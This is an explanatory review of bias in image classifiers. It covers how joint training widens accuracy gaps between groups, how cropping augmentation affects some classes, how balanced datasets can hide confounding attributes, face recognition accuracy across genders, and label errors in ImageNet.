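Bell and Sagun then changed one setting of the ResNet-18 at a time. Widening its layers brought k down almost to 1. A wider network has more features available, so the two groups may compete less for them, though the experiment did not test this explanation. k rose to about 1.2 early in training and then settled a little above 1. Early stopping, which ends training before the loss has levelled off, can therefore leave a larger gap than full training.

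Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had almost no effect. This surprised Bell and Sagun, who had expected stronger decay to favour simple functions and so increase k. They also tried a penalty on how sharply the output changes with the input. With L as the ordinary loss, the network minimised

L′ = L + 10 × (‖∇ₓf(x)‖ − C)²

‖∇ₓf(x)‖ is the steepness of the network's output at input x, and C is the penalty's target steepness. A high C pushes the network towards complex functions and a low C towards simple ones. If simplicity bias causes amplification, a high C should reduce k and a low C should increase it. But k fell below 1 at every value of C tested. The penalty may have reduced k in some other way, perhaps by lowering accuracy for both groups, as LeNet's simple design seems to do.

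### Faces and household objects

The two case studies use groups of people and households. For FairFace, three paid annotators judged the age, race and gender of the person in each photograph, and the majority opinion became the label. Bell and Sagun write "black-annotated" and "white-annotated" to remind readers that these are outsiders' judgments. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on their balanced version of the dataset to assign faces to nine age ranges.

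The joint model did worst on black-annotated faces. Its gap between these faces and the other groups exceeded the estimated disparity in every comparison but one. Joint training narrowed the gap in every comparison involving white-annotated faces. If both descriptions are right, the one exception must be the comparison between black-annotated and white-annotated faces. Joint training would then have narrowed the gap between those two groups while widening the gaps between black-annotated faces and the rest.

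For Dollar Street, Bell and Sagun produced the embeddings with a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a small network on top. The gaps between the poorest income band and the other three were all larger than estimated. The gaps between the richest band and the two middle ones shrank slightly.

The Dollar Street result is harder to interpret. ImageNet contains few pictures from poorer countries, which could explain why models do badly on images from the poorest households. Bell and Sagun argue that this shortage cannot explain the amplification, presumably because separate and joint models use the same embeddings. A more serious problem is that the income bands have different mixes of objects. A model trained on one band learns how common each object is in that band, while a joint model learns the average over all four, which will be wrong for a band with an unusual mix. That could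 widen the gap even in a network with no simplicity bias. FairFace avoids this problem because its age distributions match.

Neither study fully separates neglect from the effect of having more data. The joint FairFace model trained on seven groups, with seven times as many photographs as each separate model. If training on one group's photographs helps with some groups more than others, the gaps will change for that reason too. For the CIFAR-100 tasks, Bell and Sagun argue that the size of the training set is unlikely to explain the wider gap, because the separate accuracies were higher on average than the joint ones. But they don't make clear whether those separate accuracies came from networks trained on one pair or from a network trained on all 20 categories with the other answers masked. In the second case, the network used for the "separate" accuracies had trained on far more images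 than the joint one. A fairer comparison would train the joint model on half of each group's examples, so that its total matched a separate model's.

### Extra data and oversampling

A developer who finds such a gap could unbalance the data in favour of the group on which the classifier does worse. Bell and Sagun tried this on FairFace by adding back all the black-annotated photographs they had discarded earlier, which gave this group about 1.6 times as many photographs as each of the others. The gap between this group and every other group shrank substantially. They then returned to the balanced data and made each black-annotated photograph twice as likely to enter a batch. This oversampling also reduced the gaps, but by less, probably because repeated photographs add no variety.

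The results show the gaps between groups but not each group's accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from recognising black-annotated faces better and how much from recognising others worse. When Cui and colleagues re-weighted ImageNet, for example, the easy classes were recognised worse. Bell and Sagun present the two remedies as candidates that need more testing.

Both remedies also require group labels. JTT ("just train twice") does not. It trains one network briefly, then trains a second network on data that repeats the examples the first got wrong. On CIFAR-100, Cui and colleagues found that JTT reduced accuracy by 0.9 points on easy classes, 0.8 on medium ones and 0.5 on hard ones. *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization* (2024) reports that JTT did better than ordinary training for a ResNet-18 on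 CIFAR-10. The results may differ because that experiment tuned JTT over six lengths for the first stage and four amounts of repetition, although the datasets also differ.

For language models, *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* proposes dividing the training examples into an easy and a difficult cluster by how their loss changes during training, then repeating or rephrasing the difficult ones. The method aims to improve overall performance, which does not necessarily narrow the gap between groups. Selecting examples by their loss is also risky in any classifier, because mislabelled examples tend to have a high loss and repeating them would reinforce the error.

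### Amplification in mathematical models

*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) looks for difficulty amplification in models simple enough to solve exactly. It uses ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of the inputs and penalises large weights, and a version with an adjustable number of parameters that serves as a simplified neural network. Each group has its own distribution of inputs and its own correct weights. The paper compares groups by the gap in their squared error and measures amplification with the same ratio as k. The theory reproduces amplification with equal group sizes and no spurious correlations, and simulations and tests on coloured handwritten digits agree with it.

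An even simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose there is one input x, with mean 0, and the correct output is w_A·x in group A and w_B·x in group B. With unlimited data and no noise, separate models learn the right weight and make no errors. A joint model trained on equal numbers from each group has the smallest total squared error at

w = (v_A·w_A + v_B·w_B) / (v_A + v_B)

Here v_A and v_B are the variances of x in the two groups. If v_A is 2, v_B is 1 and the correct weights w_A and w_B differ by 1, then the shared weight w lies a third of the way from w_A to w_B. The mean squared error is 2 × (1/3)² = 0.22 on group A and 1 × (2/3)² = 0.44 on group B. Group B does worse because its smaller inputs have less influence on the shared weight.

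This model can learn only straight lines, so simplicity bias plays no part in the result. Joint training can widen a gap just because two groups follow different rules and one model cannot fit both exactly. The groups also have different correct weights in the main worked example of Subramonian and colleagues. A factor above 1 therefore does not prove simplicity bias, and some of the amplification in Bell and Sagun's networks may come from fitting one model to groups with different rules.

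Theory and experiment also differ on when to stop training. Bell and Sagun's networks showed the most amplification early in training, whereas Subramonian and colleagues find that stopping early or choosing the right penalty can reduce it. Both could be true, because a network has not yet learned the hard group early in training, but if trained too long it may fit noise that harms one group more than the other. The training length that minimizes the gap would then depend on the data and the model.

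*Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) analysed a linear classifier learning two groups with different labelling rules, and found that the group with the lower error can change during training. A group whose inputs vary more has larger inputs on average, so it dominates the early steps and its error falls sooner. Later, the relative size of the groups matters more, and a larger group with less variation can overtake it. If the groups are equal in size, the more variable one keeps its advantage. The paper's experiments with deeper networks on real images supported these results. Among ImageNet classes, however, those with more variable embeddings had lower accuracy. Variation can therefore help a group by increasing its influence on the weights, or harm it by blurring its boundary with other groups.

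These theories make amplification on balanced data plausible but don't establish how large it is in practice. The networks that Bell and Sagun trained from start to finish were small by current standards, and with larger encoders they trained only a single layer on fixed embeddings. Amplification decreased with network width but increased with accuracy, so the results don't clearly predict how much a large modern classifier would show.

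### Does data augmentation harm some classes?

Data augmentation can also favour some classes over others, and two groups of researchers have reached nearly opposite conclusions about this. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, studied random cropping, which cuts out part of each training image and enlarges it. They trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with increasingly severe crops, down to 8% of the image, and averaged results over 20 networks. Overall accuracy rose, but accuracy on barn spiders fell from 68% to 46% and on academic gowns from 62% to 40%.

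Balestriero and colleagues suggest that cropping removes the evidence for some classes sooner than for others. When they tested trained networks on cropped images, some classes were still recognisable with only 8% of the picture left, while others became harder to recognise once half of it was gone. A dataset with equal numbers of images per class can therefore have unequal numbers of usable images after cropping. The loss of accuracy can also carry over to other tasks. When they reused the ImageNet encoders to classify 10,000 kinds of plants and animals, accuracy on one kind fell from 70% to 30% if the encoder had been trained with cropping.

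Cropping helped most classes, however. In a statistical test at the 99% level, it failed to help 2.6% of classes with ResNet-50, 0.7% with a vision transformer and none with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer design. Chance alone could produce up to 1%, so only the ResNet-50 result clearly shows harm. Weight decay failed to help many more classes, 15% with ResNet-50 and 64% with ConvNeXt-Tiny.

Cui and colleagues found that augmentation gives hard classes the largest gains. They trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with an automatically chosen set of distortions, Mixup (which blends two images) and CutMix (which pastes part of one image into another). Together these raised accuracy by 1.4 points on easy classes, 2.5 on medium ones and 4.7 on hard ones. On CIFAR-100, CutMix alone added 3.8 points on hard classes and none on easy ones. The CIFAR-100 result may be somewhat inflated, because the baseline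 network's own scores determined which classes counted as hard, and some of those classes would probably have improved in any new training run.

The two findings are compatible because they describe different quantities. Cui and colleagues averaged over thirds of the classes, which can hide large losses in individual classes. If 50 classes in the hard third of ImageNet each lost 5 points and the other 283 each gained 6.4, the third would still gain 4.7 points on average. Mixup and CutMix also differ from cropping in that they adjust the label to match the image. A picture made of 70% dog and 30% car gets a label in the same proportions, whereas a crop that has lost its subject keeps the original label. The title of *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) indicates that adjusting labels still does not make the effect equal for all classes.

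Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) repeated the cropping experiment in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* and checked the answers against improved labels that allow several correct answers per image. The 50 most affected classes lost an average of 5 points of accuracy by the original labels, but only 1 by the improved labels. For barn spiders, the most severe cropping gave the best accuracy by the improved labels. However, 37 classes still lost more than 4 points by the improved labels, compared with 83 by the original labels. This count somewhat overstates the damage, because it compares each class's accuracy under severe cropping with its best result at any setting, and the best of several noisy results is partly luck.

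The remaining losses came mostly from confusion between related classes. A close crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the network learns to call wheels cars. Balestriero and colleagues had exempted the harmed classes from cropping, but this didn't help them. In this example, exempting wheels leaves the misleading crops of cars in the training data. Kirichenko and colleagues instead used milder crops for the classes that other images were more often mistaken for, such as "car". The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet under each policy.

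| Accuracy in % | All classes | 50 harmed classes | Other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe crops for every class | 76.8 | 53.9 | 78.0 |
| Mild crops for every class | 74.7 | 59.1 | 75.5 |
| No random crops for harmed classes | 76.1 | 43.0 | 77.9 |
| Milder crops for 50 classes that attract wrong guesses | 76.7 | 56.3 | 77.8 |

Exempting the harmed classes from the cropping lowered their accuracy by about 11 points. Using milder crops for the classes they were confused with raised it by 2.4 points and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.1. That gain is a little under half of the 5.2-point difference between severe and mild cropping on the harmed classes. This is good evidence that overlap between classes causes part of the damage, because the remedy acts directly on that overlap.

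## What can a dataset hide when its counts are balanced?

Bell and Sagun could equalise the racial groups in FairFace because annotators had recorded a race for every face, but annotators don't record most of what a photograph shows. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 pictures of cats and 1,000 of dogs, and checks that half of each were taken indoors. If 600 of the dogs and 10 of the cats wear leashes, but the dataset doesn't record leashes, the check will miss this imbalance. Dogs make up 98% of the animals wearing leashes, and a network that learns this will tend to misclassify cats that wear them.

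Balanced counts can hide an unrecorded attribute linked to the label, which is the simplest such fault. A class can also contain a rare subtype that the class total doesn't show, and two attributes that are each unrelated to the label can predict it when combined.

### A rare subtype inside a large class

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) mentions the hairless cat, whose wrinkled skin looks more like an elephant's than like fur. Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 pictures of elephants and 1,000 of cats, and 20 of the cats are hairless. A classifier that uses only skin texture is right on 99% of all pictures and 98% of the cats, but gets every hairless cat wrong. Collecting another 1,000 pictures of each animal in the same way would add about 20 hairless cats, so the proportions would stay the same. Somebody has to know about hairless cats and look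 for them, or use a method that searches for such groups automatically.

The same can happen with diseases. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues point out in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022) that hereditary hair loss follows a different pattern in women than in men. A dataset could hold equal numbers of people with and without hair loss and still contain too few examples of the female pattern.

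### Two attributes that predict the label only together

The third fault is easiest to see with invented counts. A dataset holds 200 cows and 200 camels:

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | 100 cows | 100 camels |
| Sand | 100 camels | 100 cows |

Every row and every column contains 100 cows and 100 camels, so knowing only the background, or only the time of day, gives a 50% chance of naming the right animal. Knowing both is enough to name it every time, because the animals on grass by day and on sand by night are all cows, and the rest are all camels.

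The attribute factor in Yang and colleagues' formula shows the same thing. Grass appears in half the cow pictures and half of all pictures, so its factor is 1. Grass by day appears in half the cow pictures but only a quarter of all pictures, so its factor for cows is 2. Its factor for camels is 0.

A classifier that learned this rule would call a cow on grass at night a camel. If the four missing combinations were as common in use as the four in the training data, its accuracy would fall from 100% to 50%. To catch the problem, a developer with ten yes-or-no attributes would have to check 45 pairs as well as the ten attributes. Even that might not be enough, since three attributes can determine the label when no pair of them predicts it, and ten attributes form 120 triples.

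However, a network does not have to learn the rule about background and daylight, which is hard to represent, because body shape also separates cows from camels. Let g be 1 for grass and −1 for sand, let d be 1 for day and −1 for night, and suppose the score a·g + b·d + c should be positive for cows and negative for camels. The two kinds of cow picture require a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, and adding these gives c > 0. The two kinds of camel picture require a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0, which gives c < 0. No weights can satisfy both, so the encoder would first have to build a feature that combines background and daylight.

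Hermann and colleagues cite earlier findings that networks favour features with a linear relationship to the label over those that need a nonlinear transformation. Simplicity bias should therefore make a network favour body shape when the animals are large and clear. The risk is greater when the animals are small or blurred, or when the combination has a simple appearance. Sunlit grass, for instance, has a shade of green that a network could detect without representing grass and daylight separately.

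Balancing every combination of attributes doesn't solve the problem, because it also removes the information a classifier needs. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that, for text data, too little balancing leaves spurious correlations and too much discards meaningful signal. It cites a finding that in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the words "cat" and "sleeping" are correlated with the label "contradiction". A developer could make each word equally common under every label, but the meaning of a sentence depends on how its words combine. If every combination were equally common too, the text would no longer help to predict the label. Similarly, if cows in an image dataset had humps as often as camels, humps would no longer help to tell the two apart. Someone therefore has to decide which attributes define the class before balancing the others.

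### Equal labels for men and women

Wang and colleagues measured how well a classifier's outputs reveal a person's gender after the training data are balanced by gender. They used COCO, which labels 80 kinds of object in its photographs, and imSitu, which labels each photograph with one action, such as cooking. They kept only pictures with people, then discarded some until each label occurred about equally often with men and with women. They trained a ResNet-50 to predict the objects or actions, and a second network to predict the person's gender from the ResNet's outputs. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

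The table shows how often these guesses were right, next to the results for their baseline, the true labels with random errors added.

| Training data | Men / women | From labels with random errors (%) | From model outputs (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, unbalanced | 16,225 / 6,601 | 60.5 | 70.5 | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 3,078 / 3,078 | 52.9 | 63.2 | 10.4 |
| imSitu, unbalanced | 14,199 / 10,102 | 56.5 | 76.9 | 20.5 |
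| imSitu, balanced | 7,342 / 7,342 | 53.2 | 74.8 | 21.6 |

Balancing removed nearly all the information about gender from the labels, but it hardly changed the difference in gender information between the labels and the model's outputs. The COCO data was not perfectly balanced, because a picture can have several labels and removing the picture changes the count for each of them. Even so, no label occurred more than 1.08 times as often with one gender as with the other.

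Wang and colleagues attribute the result to unlabelled details. If children often appear in cooking pictures, a model may treat a child as a sign of cooking. Children also appear more often with women than with men, so the model will predict cooking too often for women, even if the dataset shows equal numbers of men and women cooking.

Another of their experiments supports this explanation. When they covered each person in the unbalanced data with a black box, the difference fell by about half, to 5.3 points on COCO and 10.1 on imSitu. The rest must come from the surroundings or from the size and shape of the boxes. Covering people also made the models much less accurate, particularly on imSitu.

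The size of the difference is uncertain because the second network received the ResNet's outputs as numerical scores but the true labels only as yes or no. Scores carry more information, which could produce part of the difference with or without balancing. The results also don't show whether the models made more mistakes on one gender.

Changing the encoder reduced the difference more than changing the counts did. Wang and colleagues trained the ResNet to predict the labels while making its embeddings as unhelpful as possible for guessing gender. The difference fell to 4.6 points on the unbalanced COCO data and 6.6 on imSitu. The F1 score, which drops when labels are missed or wrongly added, fell by 1.2 and 2.3 points.

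### Face recognition with equal numbers of men and women

Face recognition systems check whether two photographs show the same person. A network turns each face into an embedding, and the system reports a match if the two embeddings are similar enough. It can miss a true match or accept a false one. Most of these systems are less accurate for women, and a common explanation is that their training data contains fewer women than men.

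Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) tested this explanation in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* They trained 42 ResNet-50 networks, one for each combination of two face datasets, three loss functions and seven mixtures of men and women. They measured the share of true matches each network found when it accepted one false match in 100,000 comparisons.

They first balanced the full collections by removing men. This often narrowed the gap in match rates between men and women somewhat, but rarely removed it. Men still had the higher match rate in 22 of 24 comparisons. The gap was smaller than with the full data in 16 comparisons and larger in seven. In the remaining comparison, the network failed almost completely on both sexes before and after balancing.

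The other five mixtures had equal numbers of images, which separates the effect of the mixture from that of the amount of data. The table shows the men's match rate minus the women's, in percentage points, for the most accurate combination of loss function and training collection.

| Test photographs | No women | 25% women | 50% women | 75% women | Only women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police photographs, Caucasian | 4.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.0 | −6.8 |
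| Police photographs, African American | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.6 | −3.6 |
| Celebrities, from the web | 18.4 | 20.4 | 24.6 | 14.0 | 15.9 |
| University, controlled conditions | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.36 |

The accuracy gap between men and women was smallest with 75% women on all four sets. (The paper's abstract says it was smallest with more men than women, which contradicts the results.) A developer could therefore choose a mixture to equalise accuracy, but it would not usually contain equal numbers of men and women or give the best accuracy for either sex.

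Training on more pictures of women did not reliably improve results for women either. Training only on men gave the best results for men in 20 of the 24 combinations, but training only on women gave the best results for women in only six. In one combination, the match rate for African American women was 63% after training only on women and 78% when men made up a quarter of the data.

### What the face datasets did not count

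If the number of women in the training data doesn't explain the gap, the amount of face visible in the photographs may, according to the 2023 review *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy*. In the police photographs, the face filled 25 to 45% of the picture for most women and 45 to 70% for most men, because women's hairstyles cover more of the face and their faces are smaller on average.

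The review describes an experiment in which researchers equalised visible face area in the test photographs. They masked the outer parts of every picture and paired each woman's photograph with a man's that showed nearly the same area of face. They did not retrain the network, which had learned from a collection with far fewer women than men. Women's rate of missed matches fell to or slightly below men's in the Caucasian and African American groups, and the gap shrank in the Asian group. Women still had more false matches, so visible face area explains the gap in missed matches but not the gap in false matches. Matching the faces on width, height or proportions made no noticeable difference, which suggests that the effect did not come simply from using matched pictures.

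The effect was weaker in less controlled photographs. Wu and Bowyer (2023), in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, matched the visible area in pictures from the web. This reduced the difference between men and women in similarity scores for true matches by an average of 24% across four racial groups, though not consistently for Indian faces. The difference grew again when they also removed men with facial hair.

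Wu and Bowyer mainly criticize datasets that others had presented as fair or balanced. BUPT-BalancedFace, a training set, has 7,000 people from each of four ethnic groups. Two of the test sets, BFW and DemogPairs, also have equal numbers of people in each group. None of the three controls for head pose, brightness or image quality. Brightness runs from under 10 to over 220, although Wu and Bowyer consider only about 116 to 199 well exposed. Such a wide range leaves room for conditions to differ between groups, though it does not prove that they do.

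They checked whether this mattered by building their own test set from the same source as BFW. They removed mislabelled people and pictures with poor lighting, poor quality or a turned head, and did not equalise the number of people per group. They then set the match threshold using the results for white men. The false match rate for Asian women was 53 times that of white men on BFW and 16 times on the new set. On a random selection of the same size from the same source, it was 27 times. BFW's equal counts had evidently not made the comparison fairer. The remaining factor of 16 must have other causes, possibly including the network's training data.

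### Why a weak link can outweigh a better cue

A leftover correlation can matter even when it is weak and the object itself is a much better guide to the label. Hermann and colleagues explain why by distinguishing a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract and use it. A large background can be more available than a small animal even if it is less predictive.

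To vary the two separately, they created artificial examples from two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. For a class labelled y = 1 or y = −1, each number follows a normal distribution with mean yμ and standard deviation 1. Predictivity is then the chance that the number has the same sign as the label:

ρ = P(z < μ), where z is a standard normal variable

Each feature's value is multiplied by a factor a, its amplification, and spread over 100 inputs. A larger a makes the feature more available without making it more predictive. When the classes were balanced and the core feature was right 90% of the time, networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would. With enough amplification, they relied on it more than on the core feature even when the shortcut was less predictive. This bias grew with the number of layers and was nearly absent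 in linear models.

In their theory of a simple network with one nonlinear layer, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ, where a is the feature's amplification. A core feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, while a background that is right 60% of the time has μ = 0.25. The background therefore has more influence if its amplification is more than about five times that of the core feature. With exact balance, the background's μ is 0 and its amplification makes no difference, but a small leftover correlation can have a disproportionate effect. The theory relies on several approximations, and predicts only which feature has more influence, not how many errors will result.

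Hermann and colleagues also ran tests on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell land birds from water birds. They trained ResNet-18s on pictures in which the kind of bird matched the label 99% of the time, and varied how often the background matched it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy fell sharply on birds whose background didn't match their kind. The best possible classifier would have lost far less accuracy, because it would have relied on the bird.

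They then made the background less available without changing its correlation with the label. Accuracy on birds with the wrong background rose when they enlarged the bird, and also when they removed patches of the background, turned it grey, blurred it or added noise. The unchanged correlation cannot explain these gains. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet showed similar effects when they retrained only its final layer, although pretraining made it more robust.

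### When balancing works

Brown and colleagues report a case in which balancing did remove a shortcut. They trained networks to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. Patients with effusion were slightly older, averaging 51.3 years against 48.2 for those without. The networks' error rates varied with age, but this alone did not show that age was the cause, because a network can encode a patient's age without using it.

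To find out, they added a second output that predicted age and varied its influence on the encoder. In some networks this output pushed the encoder to represent age strongly, and in others it pushed age out of the embeddings. The resulting 125 networks encoded different amounts of information about age. If the networks used age as a shortcut, error rates should vary more with age in those that encoded it more strongly.

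They repeated the experiment twice, once after discarding some patients to widen the age difference to 11.2 years, and once after discarding others to roughly match the ages. In the table, a stronger negative correlation more strongly suggests a shortcut. AUC is the chance that a network scores a random patient with effusion higher than a random patient without it.

| Training data | Correlation between age-prediction error and unfairness | AUC |
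|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.22 (p = 0.016) | 0.882 |
| Age difference widened | −0.67 (p < 0.001) | 0.901 |
| Ages matched | 0.12 (p = 0.22) | 0.883 |

Matching the ages removed the sign of a shortcut without reducing overall performance. A nonsignificant correlation is weak evidence by itself, but the error rates support the same conclusion. Among networks that encoded age about equally strongly, performance varied by an average of 1.6% per decade of age with matched data and 47% with the widened age difference. Networks trained on matched data still encoded the patients' ages, but using that information would have done little to improve their predictions.

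This result is compatible with that of Wang and colleagues. Brown and colleagues measured whether error rates varied with age, while Wang and colleagues measured whether outputs revealed gender, which can happen even if error rates are equal. The images may also matter, because chest X-rays show the same part of the body in a standard view and so may contain fewer unlabelled details, such as the children in the cooking pictures, that are linked to both the label and the group.

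Balancing age would not solve every problem that appears to involve age. Brown and colleagues studied a skin classifier that was much less sensitive to acne in older patients. Age was a plausible shortcut because patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, but the correlation between age encoding and unfairness was only −0.18 and not significant (p = 0.07). They suggest that differences in how a condition looks, or in label or image quality, could cause such a gap. The first of these would be a hidden subtype. Their evidence against a shortcut is not strong, however, because the correlation was almost as large as the −0.22 they counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data.

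### Was the data biased all along?

One could object that none of these datasets was well distributed. In the cow and camel pictures, a combination of attributes is perfectly linked to the label, and the "balanced" face datasets did not balance brightness. On this view, the errors come from biased data and are not puzzling.

Whether the cow and camel data is biased depends partly on what "spurious correlation" means, and *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* notes that researchers define the term inconsistently. The data is biased if the term covers any link between the label and something that does not define the class, but clean if it covers only links between the label and single recorded attributes. Under either definition, a developer who counted classes, backgrounds and times of day would have approved the dataset.

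The objection also becomes untestable if it covers attributes that nobody has identified, because some unknown imbalance could be blamed for any error. Testing it requires naming the attribute, measuring it, and checking whether the errors shrink when it is equalised. Researchers have done this for visible face area and for age in chest X-rays. Wang and colleagues did not count the children in their photographs, so that explanation is still a guess.

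## How many errors come from labels and class definitions?

Accuracy is calculated by treating each test image's label as the only correct answer. In ImageNet, the label is often wrong or not the only correct answer. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to how the dataset's makers collected the labels. Automated tools gathered photographs from the web for each class, and crowd workers then confirmed that the named object was in the picture. The workers saw only that class's definition, so they did not judge which of the 1,000 classes fit the photograph best.

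### Four kinds of supposed mistake

Some labels are wrong. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports a suspension bridge labelled "pier" and a sidewinder labelled as another snake, the Saharan horned viper. A model that correctly answers "suspension bridge" for the first image is counted as making an error.

Other photographs show objects from several classes. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a picture labeled "ox" that also shows a barn and a fence. The fault is in the task, which allows only one answer when all three are correct.

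Classes can also overlap in meaning. ImageNet has a class called "sunglasses" and another called "sunglass", which is officially defined as a lens for starting fires, but both contain photographs of sunglasses. The task is flawed here too, because both names fit these photographs but only one counts as correct.

Competent people may also disagree about what a picture shows. Volkov and colleagues show two photographs of white cream on skin, which could be sunscreen or body paint. They could only make an educated guess from the surroundings, such as a beach or a festival. Some error is unavoidable when the picture lacks the information needed to decide, and neither the model nor the label need be at fault.

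### Why "screen" scored 16%

The ResNet-50 that Cui and colleagues tested got only 8 of the 50 "screen" photographs right, but ImageNet also has a class called "monitor". In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) compared the test images of classes that seemed to overlap, and treated "monitor" and "screen" as one class. Volkov and colleagues distinguish the two because "screen" officially means a cathode-ray screen, and not every such screen is a monitor. But for one photograph labelled "screen", they also accept "monitor", "computer keyboard" and "website".

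Overlap between two classes can explain a score of 16%, not just one of 50%, because a classifier does not split its answers evenly. Suppose 55% of the pictures of one kind of display are labeled "monitor" and 45% are labeled "screen". The best single answer for all of them is "monitor", which is right for every picture labeled "monitor" and wrong for every picture labeled "screen". A small difference in how often each label occurs therefore produces a large gap in accuracy.

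ImageNet's separate classes for laptops and notebook computers show a gap of this sort. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on the training photographs in both classes. It matched ImageNet's label for 36% of the "laptops" and 66% of the "notebooks". If either name counts as correct, the figures rise to 80% and 83%. OpenCLIP had not learned from ImageNet's labels, so its preference for "notebook" came from elsewhere, but it affects the scores in the same way.

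The "screen" class overlaps with more than one other class. In a photograph labeled "computer mouse", Kisel and colleagues counted at least 11 other objects from the class list, including a screen, a monitor, a desktop computer and a desk. If a typical photograph in the "screen" class had six equally likely labels, a perfect observer would match the given label about 17% of the time.

Overlap alone could therefore produce a score as low as 16%. To find out whether it did, one would count how many of ResNet-50's 42 wrong answers were "monitor" or another object in the picture. If 30 of them were "monitor", merging the two classes would raise the score to 76%. If only five were, the score would be 26%, and most of the failure would need another explanation.

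### Velvet and other materials

"Velvet" overlaps with other classes in a different way, because the list of classes includes both objects and materials. It names a material, so it covers the bags and clothes that Cui and colleagues mention. Volkov and colleagues list velvet and wool among the classes that often require several labels. A woollen cardigan, for example, belongs to both "cardigan" and "wool". Merging these classes would be a mistake because they aren't synonyms, and drawing a box around the cardigan wouldn't show which label to use because both describe the same object.

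This complicates the explanation that some classes are hard because their images are more varied. Photographs of velvet vary because the class is defined by a material, which many kinds of object can be made of. More photographs would help a model recognise velvet, but would not help it predict whether the label names the material or the object.

*Bugs in the Data* (2022) examined ImageNet's 269 wild animal classes with the help of ecologists and found that 11.5% had no clear definition and 11.9% overlapped with other classes.

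### What reviewers made of the errors

Two early reviews used software to choose which labels people should check. In one of them, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) had crowd workers check the labels an algorithm flagged as suspicious, and estimated that 5.8% of ImageNet's test labels were wrong. This is probably an undercount, since nobody checked the labels that the algorithm didn't flag.

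Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected possible labels from the predictions of 19 models, then kept six models whose answers covered nearly all the correct labels. Crowd workers judged the images on which the six disagreed. About 15% of images had several valid labels. The researchers discarded 3,163 of the 50,000 test images because the workers could not agree on them. This removes many of the images that are ambiguous even to people, which makes the remaining test easier.

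Vasudevan and colleagues examined every apparent mistake that ViT-3B, a strong vision transformer, made on 20,000 test images. An earlier review had already listed the acceptable labels for each image, with more than one for about a fifth of them. Judged against those labels, the model still made 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five inspected them, discussed any disagreement over new answers and decided by majority vote. In 298 cases (44%), the panel found that the model's answer was acceptable or unclear, or that the original label was wrong or problematic.

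The other 378 were mistakes. The panel attributed 64% of them to confusion between similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. In another 14%, the picture showed something that has no ImageNet class, and the model labeled it as a similar class, such as hamster for a chinchilla. Misleading surroundings or other spurious cues accounted for 14%, and unusual examples of a class for 8%. The panel considered 41% of the mistakes "major", meaning that a person who knew the class definitions would find them obviously wrong.

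These mistakes were spread across many pairs of classes. The model confused most pairs only once or twice, and the two most common pairs five times each, so cleaning up a few bad classes would have removed few of its remaining errors.

Figures from Vasudevan and colleagues also allow a rough estimate for ResNet-50. Accepting several labels per image and merging overlapping classes raised its accuracy from 76.0% to 84.8%, which removes 37% of its errors. The same changes raised ViT-3B's accuracy from 89.5% to 97.8%, which removes 79%. The comparison is not exact, because the higher figures cover only the 20,000 images from the earlier review. Bad labels and class definitions thus account for most of the supposed errors of a very accurate model, but for a minority of those made by the kind of network in which Cui and colleagues found large gaps between classes.

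Peychev and colleagues replaced the panel with a program and applied it to 962 models. The program first accepts answers that overlap in meaning with the label or match another object in the picture. Next, it checks whether the remaining errors fall within one of 161 hand-made groups of similar classes. It then looks for objects outside the class list, atypical examples, and predicted classes that often appear alongside the true one. Missing labels explained up to 60% of a model's errors. Among the errors left after accepting several labels, confusion between similar classes explained up to 88% for animals and other organisms and up to 50% for man-made objects.

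The program assigns each error to the mildest cause that fits. If a model confuses two dog breeds because of the background, the program counts the error as confusion between similar classes, so the results may understate the role of spurious correlations. The share of unexplained errors fell as models became more accurate.

### Where the count stands in 2026

Volkov and colleagues had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 test images from scratch. The annotators rejected about 12% of the original labels and found more than one listed class in a third of the images. The table also shows how accurate EVA-02, the best model they tested, is when scored against the new labels.

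| Test images | Number | Share | EVA-02 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One listed class, original label right | 28,685 | 57.4% | 96.9% |
| Several listed classes, original label among them | 15,279 | 30.6% | 96.7% |
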